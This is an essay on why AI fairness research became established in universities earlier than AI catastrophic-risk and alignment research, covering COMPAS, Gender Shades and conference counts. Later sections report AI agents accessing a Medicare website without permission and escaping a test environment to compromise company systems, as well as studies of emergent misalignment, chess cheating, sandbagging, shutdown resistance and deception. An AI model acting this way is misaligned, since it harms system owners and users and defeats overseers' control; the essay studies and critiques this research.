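The alignment track at AAAI is larger and growing fast. Its papers filled 586 pages in 2025, and the 106 papers that dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) lists for the following year filled 979. Some would interest anyone worried about catastrophe, such as a test of language models' ability to deceive and a study of how confirmation bias affects people who supervise AI. Others are about bias against stigmatised groups, diagnosing melanoma, testing how well models write essays in Chinese, and attacking programs that predict share prices. A paper in the track counts as an AAAI paper, which is useful to a job candidate, but "alignment" evidently covers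 almost anything that makes a model behave better.

AAAI Press publishes the papers from IASEAI's second conference, so authors get a formal publication. But there are 58 papers, less than a fifth as many as in FAccT's 2026 programme, and the proceedings are meant for both fields. Their topics include tests of whether advanced models can act stealthily, fairness in recommender systems and a model that predicts foot complications in diabetic patients.

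Roytburg and Miller published their study at the conference and hope it will bring the fields together, but they note that its call for papers still put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. If the conference succeeds, it may reduce the division between the fields, but it won't give safety researchers a place where their own specialists set the standards, as FAccT did for fairness researchers.

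The Alignment Journal is more likely to do that. Its founders plan to pay and credit reviewers, since universities seldom reward informal reviewing on forums. The journal is too new to appear in any of the three counts. Its founders first announced it as a journal for foundational research on alignment, and the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count accepted only about eight papers on agent foundations in 2025.

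## Did it matter that fairness research dealt with present harms?

One explanation for fairness research's success is that software was already hurting people. If a program wrongly rates someone as likely to commit a crime, they may go to court, a journalist may write about the case, and a civil rights group may complain to a regulator. All of them need an expert who understands the program. Universities can gain students, grants and public standing by training and employing such experts. No superintelligent machine has hurt anyone, so on this account nobody had a pressing need for an expert on AI catastrophe.

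Any of these steps could fail. For example, victims may not know that a program was involved, or a regulator may prefer to hire a consultant.

### From a White House review to a class at Cornell

The first fairness workshop cited a White House review of big data, which began in January 2014 when President Obama gave a working group 90 days to study the subject. The resulting report, *Big Data* (2014), described software already in use. Chicago's police had used data on people's associates to list roughly 400 people they thought likely to be involved in violent crime. In Philadelphia, police used a program with about two dozen variables to predict which parolees would reoffend.

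Journalists and campaigners had already taken up the Chicago list. The working group's footnotes on the controversy cite the American Civil Liberties Union and *Chicago* magazine, and a nearby footnote cites a law review article on whether such predictions could give police grounds for suspicion. In the same year a coalition of campaign groups, including the privacy group EPIC, urged the president to support "algorithmic transparency", according to EPIC's *White House Report on "Big Data" Explores Price Discrimination, Opaque Decisionmaking* (2015).

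Universities took part from the start. *EEOC's Next Step in Preserving Values* (2014), a blog post about the review, lists workshops co-hosted by MIT and by New York University's Information Law Institute. Berkeley's School of Information co-hosted another. The working group then recommended that federal civil rights and consumer protection agencies "expand their technical expertise" to recognise discrimination by software. Seven months later, the organisers of the Montréal workshop quoted this recommendation in their abstract on the NeurIPS website and added, "Our workshop takes up this call."

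Barocas and Selbst had already drafted their article on big data and discrimination, so the organizers would probably have held a workshop anyway. But they could now tell engineers that the government wanted the work.

Some research money was also available. The White House counted about $77 million a year in federal spending on privacy research, a neighbouring subject that some fairness researchers also studied. The total included $25 million from the National Science Foundation for subjects such as the economics and psychology of privacy. In 2019 the foundation and Amazon each promised $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI itself.

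Lawmakers later created a more direct need for expertise. Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an impact assessment before using software to make or support decisions about people. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for assessments of how some high-risk systems will affect people's fundamental rights. In New York City, employers who use software to screen job applicants have needed a yearly independent audit since July 2023, and must publish a summary. The auditor has to calculate the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, as fairness researchers had been doing for years.

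In a 2024 FAccT paper, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked whether employers obeyed the New York law. They had 155 students look at 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. The students were taking a Cornell course listed under both communication and information science, so the law gave a university a research question, teaching material and a conference paper. But if only 18 of the 391 employers published an audit, the law had not created much work for auditors, and most of the work it did create went to commercial firms.

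The last step, from public demand to permanent posts, is harder to document because hiring committees rarely publish their reasons. A law school may have hired a fairness researcher just because it needed someone to teach employment law.

Harm and regulation are also not enough by themselves to create an academic field. In the early 1980s, airlines complained that booking systems owned by their rivals listed the rivals' flights first, and US regulators restricted the practice in 1984. No field grew out of this. The problem involved a few systems in one industry, and once one set of rules was in place, there was little for a permanent body of experts to do. Machine learning, by contrast, spread to lending, hiring, policing and welfare, and raised somewhat different questions in each.

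### Why climate science and nuclear safety found homes

Climate science suggests that a field can get into universities without pointing to people already being harmed. Few people were complaining about global warming when Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, or when Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated in 1967 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth's surface by a little over 2°C.

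But farmers, airlines and the armed forces wanted weather forecasts, so universities already taught meteorology. Someone who could model the atmosphere for next week had most of the training needed to model it for the next century. Keeling worked at an oceanography institution in the University of California, and Manabe at a government laboratory that studied weather and climate, so neither had to persuade a university to create a new department for the study of warming.

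Nuclear safety researchers studied accidents that were rare rather than purely hypothetical. In the 1950s the US government helped universities buy small reactors and paid for fellowships because the country wanted nuclear engineers. The navy and power companies hired the graduates. Regulators also required a safety analysis before licensing a reactor, which created a need for people who could write the analyses and others who could check them.

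The engineers could do this without waiting for a disaster, because they could study the parts of a reactor separately. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails to start once in every 100 tests. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts, but the risk might be much higher if a single flood could disable both. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, combined many calculations of this kind and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty but approved of the general method.

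Catastrophic-risk researchers had none of these advantages when the Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005. They had no component of a superintelligent machine to test, no regulator who wanted a safety analysis and no industry waiting to hire their students. A field therefore probably does not need to study present harms to find a university home, but it helps a great deal if someone outside the university needs its expertise now, even for a different purpose.

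This also helps to explain the position of technical AI safety. Its researchers now have real models to test, companies hire their graduates, and computer science departments would exist even if AI posed no danger. Reactor safety engineers were in roughly the same position. People who study extinction itself are not, and they have a similar complaint about climate research, even though that field has a secure home in universities. In 2022 Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and colleagues argued that climate scientists had neglected warming severe enough to threaten human extinction.

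### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many fairness researchers think that catastrophic-risk research takes attention and money away from people AI is already harming. The disagreement became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but critics replied that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected the harm the industry was already doing.

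Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) set out the complaint in detail in *Views on AI aren't binary*, though they regard the division into two camps as a caricature. Critics say that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting college students and getting sympathisers into influential positions. They fear that regulators, academics and funders will neglect serious current harms as a result. Some of the people worried about extinction deny that their side has more resources.

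Politicians and editors have made similar arguments. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads this as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial arguing that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords has said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers.

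*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that warnings about extinction distract from current harms. In one version, the warnings make AI sound impressive and so attract investment. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings did bring in money, it wouldn't follow that current harms received less attention. The paper gives more weight to the worry that technology executives might resist regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves.

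Others deny that the fields must compete. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, thinks the idea of a fight over a fixed pool of attention and resources rests mostly on misunderstandings. He would rather see both fields oppose people who want to speed AI up. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, if recommendation software spreads false rumours about vaccines, a government may find it harder to contain a deadly pandemic, so research on that software would serve both fields.

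In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the dispute in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various dangers.

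The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce people's worry about immediate harms. People generally thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely to happen.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, and judging by the figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. A small effect on opinion therefore remains possible, but the experiments give little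 support for a large one.

They also measured opinions, not budgets. People can worry about extinction without worrying any less about biased hiring software, but money a foundation spends on one can't go to the other. If a foundation has $10 million for AI research and gives $4 million to work on catastrophe, fairness researchers can get at most $6 million, however concerned its staff are about discrimination. A department with one vacancy faces a similar choice between the two fields.

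*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle questions about funding, expertise and what regulators pay attention to. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from them that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes well beyond the experiments' finding, which is about how people respond to headlines.

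Whether fairness research lost money to catastrophic-risk research depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. A donor who cares mainly about extinction might have given to pandemic prevention instead, in which case fairness researchers would have lost nothing. Submissions to FAccT, at least, kept growing while warnings about extinction were getting plenty of attention, though they might have grown even faster without those warnings.

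Some people who want governments to regulate AI more strictly have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Talking about present harms may well create more public demand than talking about extinction. But fairness researchers mostly study other harms, so this demand doesn't necessarily lead to more jobs in fairness research.

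### Have AI agents' recent failures created the same demand?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, accessed an Australian website that publishes Medicare statistics and took information without permission. The government heard about it only in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

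Catastrophic-risk researchers had long warned that AI systems might act against their developers' intentions. Incidents in which systems do so are a useful test of whether universities accept a field because it deals with present harms. If they do, these incidents should improve the researchers' prospects.

Demand from government and lawyers has appeared quickly. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties. Companies would have to report incidents such as "misaligned behavior", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A few years earlier, mostly people who worked on AI safety used that phrase. The Australian government's cyber security centre now also uses it in an alert called *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.

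Lawyers have found familiar questions in these incidents. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, also covers an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The firm asks how existing criminal and privacy law might apply when no human chose to break in. Law professors who wrote about biased software started from similar questions, so they could take up this one too.

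It is less clear that universities will supply the expertise. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which sits inside a government department, would independently test the models. The government was already setting it up before the breach became public, so the institute is not evidence that the breach created new demand. The Australian Computer Society asked where the people capable of testing models would come from, and where the plan accounted for them.

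The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* includes recommendations to explore staff exchanges and technical placements with leading AI firms, and to encourage these firms to set up research and training in Australia.

Michael Tschantz could study Google's job adverts by creating simulated users, without asking Google. But an investigator trying to find out why an agent broke into a website will usually need the company's records, and perhaps the model itself. An academic without access to them can contribute much less.

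Academics who already study automated decisions may also get some of the new work. In March 2026, before the government knew about the breach, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) criticised how little it planned to do. Their article, *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, appeared on the website of a university research centre for automated decision-making and society. Officials looking for academic advice on rogue agents may well start with centres like this one. That would give fairness researchers more work without creating a university home for catastrophic-risk research.

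It is too soon to expect many new professors, since a university can easily take a year to approve, advertise and fill a post. The growth in safety papers is also weak evidence of these incidents' effect, because most of it came between 2023 and 2025, before they happened. A department worried about agents that break into websites might also hire an ordinary computer security specialist. Better evidence would be permanent posts and required courses on why AI systems exceed their instructions, particularly at universities that had no interest in the subject before 2026.

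## Did it matter that fairness could be measured?

A doctoral student has perhaps five years to produce results that examiners can check. Fairness researchers gave students something to work on by turning public worry about biased software into quantities they could calculate from data, such as the four-fifths ratio. Catastrophic-risk researchers had much less to calculate until they could run experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Fairness research may have entered computer science departments earlier partly because a student could finish a project on it within a degree.

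### ProPublica and COMPAS

Journalists produced the data behind much of this work. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias* reported that courts across the United States increasingly used such scores to help decide who could go free and how much bail to set.

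ProPublica's reporters did not need to see inside the COMPAS program to test it. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial scores, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. Then they checked who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above 4 as "higher risk".

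| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders whom COMPAS labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders whom COMPAS labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk defendants who did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher-risk, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against them. Northpointe, the program's developer, analysed the same data and rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a score should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. By that standard COMPAS did fairly well, since about six in ten higher-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

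ProPublica had borrowed its method from a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme. The method required little more than counting people in a two-by-two table. ProPublica also published the data, which saved other researchers months of work. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law journal article, used the same file to examine how COMPAS treated Hispanic defendants. An online statistics lesson, *Predicting Crime*, has students load the file's 7,214 rows and redo the analysis.

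Wide use of ProPublica's data also spread a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported that ProPublica had made an important processing error by keeping some reoffenders whom its two-year rule should have excluded. The error inflates the reoffending rate but not the false alarm rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

### Why both sides could be right

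ProPublica and Northpointe had each done their sums correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that their two standards of fairness conflict whenever one group reoffends more than another. Alexandra Chouldechova worked at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College, which combines information systems with public policy. The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

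Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people the program labels high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders it labels low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it labels high risk.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 where half reoffend, p is 0.5. A program with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 labels 60% of the 500 reoffenders high risk, or 300 people. Those 300 must make up 60% of everyone it labels high risk, so it labels 500 people high risk, and 200 of them are false alarms. The group has 500 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 200 ÷ 500 = 40%.

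Now use the same program on 1,000 people of whom 30% reoffend. It catches 180 of the 300 reoffenders, labels 300 people high risk and raises 120 false alarms. But this group has 700 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 120 ÷ 700, or about 17%. The equation gives the same answers:

0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17

People the program labels high risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to be labeled high risk.

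Adjusting the program could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% as well. But if the PPV stayed at 0.6, the program would miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the other group. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates, the predictions are perfect, or the program identifies no reoffenders.

For COMPAS, the base rates explain a good deal of the gap in false positive rates. If the program had had its overall PPV of 61% and FNR of 37% for both groups, the equation would still give false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, fairly close to the 45% and 23% that ProPublica found.

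This doesn't settle who was right about COMPAS. ProPublica counted arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, then part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a program can predict arrests very well while passing on the unfairness. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the equation doesn't determine whether it is worse to jail someone needlessly or to release someone who reoffends.

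It was still an excellent problem for a young field. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, the case was in the news, and anyone could download the data. Chouldechova mentions two other teams that were proving closely related results at about the same time. One included Jon Kleinberg, who later reviewed for the first FAT*. Students could build on these results by asking how to trade one kind of error for another, or what happens with three groups instead of two.

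### A master's thesis about faces

Gender Shades, the audit of facial analysis software that divided the audience at the first FAT*, began in 2016 as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT. Her struggles with face detection software inspired it, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The thesis, *Gender shades* (2017), already contained the main idea of building a better-balanced set of photographs and testing commercial products on it.

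The conference paper *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The portraits were on government websites under permissive licences, and these countries had many women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type.

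| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of around 90%, even though darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the portraits, accounted for well over half of the errors. The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, which might have explained the difference. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and included people of many skin types. All three products again did worst on darker-skinned women.

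The companies had not disclosed how they trained their software, but the study did not need that information. Another student could study speech recognition or a hiring test the same way, by collecting examples, running them through the product and breaking down the errors by group. But guessing someone's sex from a parliamentary portrait is a very different task from identifying a suspect on security footage, where an error could get an innocent person arrested. Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on less carefully taken pictures, but they had not measured that.

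### What makes research "doable"

The interview study *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) shows how considerations like these affect what computer scientists choose to work on. It uses an idea from the sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer laboratories. Fujimura thought a problem became "doable" when researchers could fit the experiment to the laboratory's staff, money and equipment, and fit both to what funders, journals and colleagues wanted.

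Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe in 2022. Some had started working on fairness before it was fashionable. One remembered searching the internet for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair. Another recalled "a relatively tough period" of several years when most people in machine learning did not think the subject was important.

Datasets helped early researchers persuade their colleagues, because they could train an ordinary program on biased data and show which people it treated worse. Later, researchers turned fairness into metrics and packaged them as software, so that a bank could request a particular metric and other laboratories could compare results. Fairness then looked much like any other machine learning problem, and professors could assign it to the staff and students they already had. This mattered because professors, one of whom called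 the projects "just a funding tool", had to keep people employed on grants that typically lasted three to five years.

Researchers found it much harder to fit in work with the people a system affects. One could not think of a project that had got as far as involving a real end user. Another wanted to test how users saw a system but asked colleagues to stand in for them. A third sent doctoral students to partner organisations for several days to do "short ethnographic studies", although ethnography normally requires a long stay and the students had no formal training in it.

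Only ten people were interviewed, and most came from the European project whose output had prompted the study. They were also recalling decisions from years earlier. But critics of Frickel and Gross wanted to know how helpful conditions lead to particular results, and a plausible answer for computer science, based on these interviews, is that a professor with two years of funding left and a student who can program will usually choose a problem that has a dataset.

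The interviews also show that being able to measure fairness was not enough. The early researchers already had data and ways to measure discrimination while their colleagues were ignoring them. Other people began to care about the results only around 2015.

### Did the numbers crowd out the social questions?

Some of the people who had made fairness measurable also worried about doing so. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had helped turn the four-fifths rule into a formula, and Andrew Selbst had co-written *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. The three of them and two social scientists argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) that computer scientists were leaving out the social context that makes a decision fair or unfair.

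A hypothetical program recommends releasing 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants before trial. Judges follow every recommendation to release a white defendant but overrule one in three for Black defendants. The program is balanced when measured by its recommendations, yet 60% of white defendants are released and only 40% of Black defendants are. Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for the mistake of studying the program without the judge.

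Selbst and colleagues also describe a "portability trap". Programmers like to reuse code, so a method for making loan decisions fair may end up being used in court, where different things matter. If a company's screening wrongly lets a job applicant through, the company holds an extra interview, but a person whom a court wrongly labels dangerous may stay in jail. People can't use a formula to decide how much weight each error deserves. Selbst and colleagues add that people argue about fairness politically and change their minds, so writing one definition into software means taking a side.

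The objection is strong, and the interviews suggest that computer science laboratories did neglect some social questions because they were awkward to study. It is less clear that measurement drove those questions out of the field as a whole. Selbst and colleagues presented their criticism at FAT*, the conference it was aimed at, which gave the social sciences and humanities their own track a year later. The attention COMPAS attracted may even have given critics an audience they would otherwise have lacked.

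Being able to measure fairness mattered more in some university departments than in others. Formulas and datasets were close to essential for computer science departments, but legal scholarship could do without them. Barocas and Selbst's law review article, for instance, needed no dataset.

### Catastrophic risk without data

In 2010, researchers who wanted to study AI catastrophe had no data like the Broward County file. No AI system had escaped human control, so they had no cases to compare and no failure rate to calculate. Nor could they score past predictions of human extinction, because people can only observe outcomes in which humanity has survived.

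Researchers relied largely on thought experiments instead. In the most famous, from a 2003 philosophy paper by Nick Bostrom, a machine far more capable than people has the sole aim of making paperclips. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use for paperclips, not because it hates them. The example illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal can be disastrous if a powerful enough system pursues it.

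A philosopher can look for a faulty step in this argument, but it is much harder to say what a computer science student could have done with it. Researchers did prove theorems about simplified systems, including the off-switch theorems, and they collected examples of simple programs that exploited loopholes in their scoring rules. But we can learn only a little about how a far more capable system would behave from a program that cheats at a video game. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe", and the shortage of anything to test probably contributed to that.

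### Experiments on misbehaving models

With large language models, these researchers had something to test. They could ask a model the same question a thousand times, change one detail and measure how the answers differed. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, examines how technical safety experiments make speculative risks about rogue AI "tangible", for example by creating a small version of a feared situation or showing that a behaviour can happen at least once.

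Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks for their paper *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026). In each example, the assistant answered a request for code with code that contained a security flaw, and did not mention the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband.

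On a selected set of questions, the retrained model gave such "misaligned" answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The figure was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

Betley and colleagues also trained models for comparison. Models trained on secure code did not behave like this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up on the apparent intention behind the code. Other groups got similar results by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, with misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. How the bad behaviour spreads from one task to others remains unclear, according to Nature Asia's summary.

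This is the same sort of research as Gender Shades. The team took a commercial product, built a test, counted the bad results and ruled out some simple explanations. A first version, *Emergent Misalignment*, appeared in 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and several of the researchers had university affiliations. The MATS fellowship also lists the paper among its research, so one project could satisfy both a donor-funded training programme and a conference that computer science departments respect.

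### The lesson of the signing chimpanzee

Other experiments have been less careful. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want. They thought the field was repeating mistakes that psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when trying to teach apes to talk.

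Washoe, a young chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers were thrilled, but they didn't know how often such an apt pair would occur by chance. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace, hoping to prove that apes could use language, recorded a chimpanzee called Nim and analysed the signs statistically. The recordings showed trainers unconsciously prompting Nim with the right signs, and Nim's longest "sentence" was a sixteen-sign request for an orange. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published.

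Summerfield and colleagues first complain that safety researchers rely on anecdotes. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a proper comparison. In an experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This may show only that models follow instructions. In another experiment, models played chess against a very strong program, and some cheated. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as good evidence. But the experimenters also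 counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, when the model may just have played badly.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that nobody has a clear theory of what would count as scheming. If researchers tell a model to finish a set of sums at all costs and then tell it to shut down, it may do either, and if it continues, journalists report that a machine resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model choosing which of two desserts to recommend would be in much the same position, and nobody would be frightened. They also object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm, because a model can play many characters, just as an actor can play a gangster without being a criminal.

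They ask for better methods because they think the risks "should be taken seriously". Their criticism would be stronger if they offered a way to tell when a new field has repeated the ape researchers' mistakes, but most of their specific examples are convincing. Among the main studies they cite as evidence of scheming, they found none that had yet passed formal peer review.

Betley and colleagues avoid most of these faults. They report how often the behaviour occurs, include comparisons that could have proved them wrong, and went through peer review twice. But they describe the misbehaviour as diffuse rather than directed at a goal, and their results are not evidence of scheming. A model's statement that machines should rule the world does not show that the model could plan to bring this about, or would try. Fairness researchers had a similar problem when they measured a hiring ratio and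 called it disparate impact. In both fields, researchers can end up measuring what is easy to measure instead of what people fear.

### Did more papers follow the experiments?

The timing fits reasonably well. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and safety papers at the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count increased about eightfold between 2023 and 2025. One would expect a delay of about a year or two, since students had to learn the methods, run the experiments and get the papers accepted. But researchers could already experiment on language models in 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and few safety papers followed at first. Perhaps the earlier models were too weak to misbehave in interesting ways. The effect Betley and colleagues found is barely visible in weak models.

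Chatbot companies' own need for safety research, larger donations and public worry could also explain the growth. Agent foundations, which has little use for experiments on chatbots, did not share in the growth, even though people worried about catastrophe supported it too. This suggests that ease of measurement mattered. But companies will also pay for most of the subjects that are easy to test on today's models, so their funding could explain the difference instead.

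Research on scheming helps a little to separate ease of testing from other causes. People can now run experiments on scheming, and some of the results have become famous, but the same ten conferences accepted very few papers devoted to it. Some researchers evidently preferred to publish on blogs and social media, where Summerfield and colleagues found much of this work, so being able to run experiments did not guarantee that researchers would write conference papers.

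## Did reputation keep catastrophic-risk research out?

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society in the field, asked a group of prominent researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI systems on a large scale. Its members associated such worries with science fiction and futurists. They suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", such as protecting privacy and getting programs to explain their reasoning.

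Five years before the first fairness workshop, a young researcher could already tell which questions senior people in AI respected. The panel did, however, see value in methods for verifying how complex systems behave, which would now count as technical AI safety.

Bart Selman, one of the panel's chairs, later said that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He said in *Intelligence Explosion* that, about five years after the panel met, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

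### Dismissals in the 2010s

Many prominent researchers remained unconvinced that catastrophic risk from AI was worth worrying about. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng thought lost jobs were a more realistic concern.

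Later that year the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked AAAI's Fellows, its most distinguished members, when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, 67.5% of them "in more than 25 years" and 25% "never". Etzioni concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked the Fellows about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he later apologised to Bostrom for this.

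Lawyers could be dismissive too. In a 2017 law review essay on AI policy, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that predictions of an AI apocalypse came almost entirely from people who had never worked in the field, such as Bostrom, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He also thought the paperclip machine implausible, because it would have to be both primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity.

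Calo joked in a footnote that Bostrom must be "wrong about something", since he had argued elsewhere that we probably live in a computer simulation made by our descendants, which can't be true if AI kills everyone first. But Bostrom's simulation paper offered three possibilities, one of which was that humanity dies out before it can run such simulations. Calo was a careful scholar writing for other lawyers, and evidently did not think this subject needed the same care as the rest of the essay.

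The critics were still willing to discuss the subject. Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) describes a symposium at that year's NIPS conference where Ng, Yann LeCun of Facebook and others debated whether to worry about human-level AI. According to a commenter on the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun said that such AI was not near but that people should be talking about it. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reports that LeCun also attended a private meeting on AI's risks in January 2017. A doctoral student would have found it awkward to work on a problem that Ng compared to overpopulation on Mars, but nobody was banning the topic.

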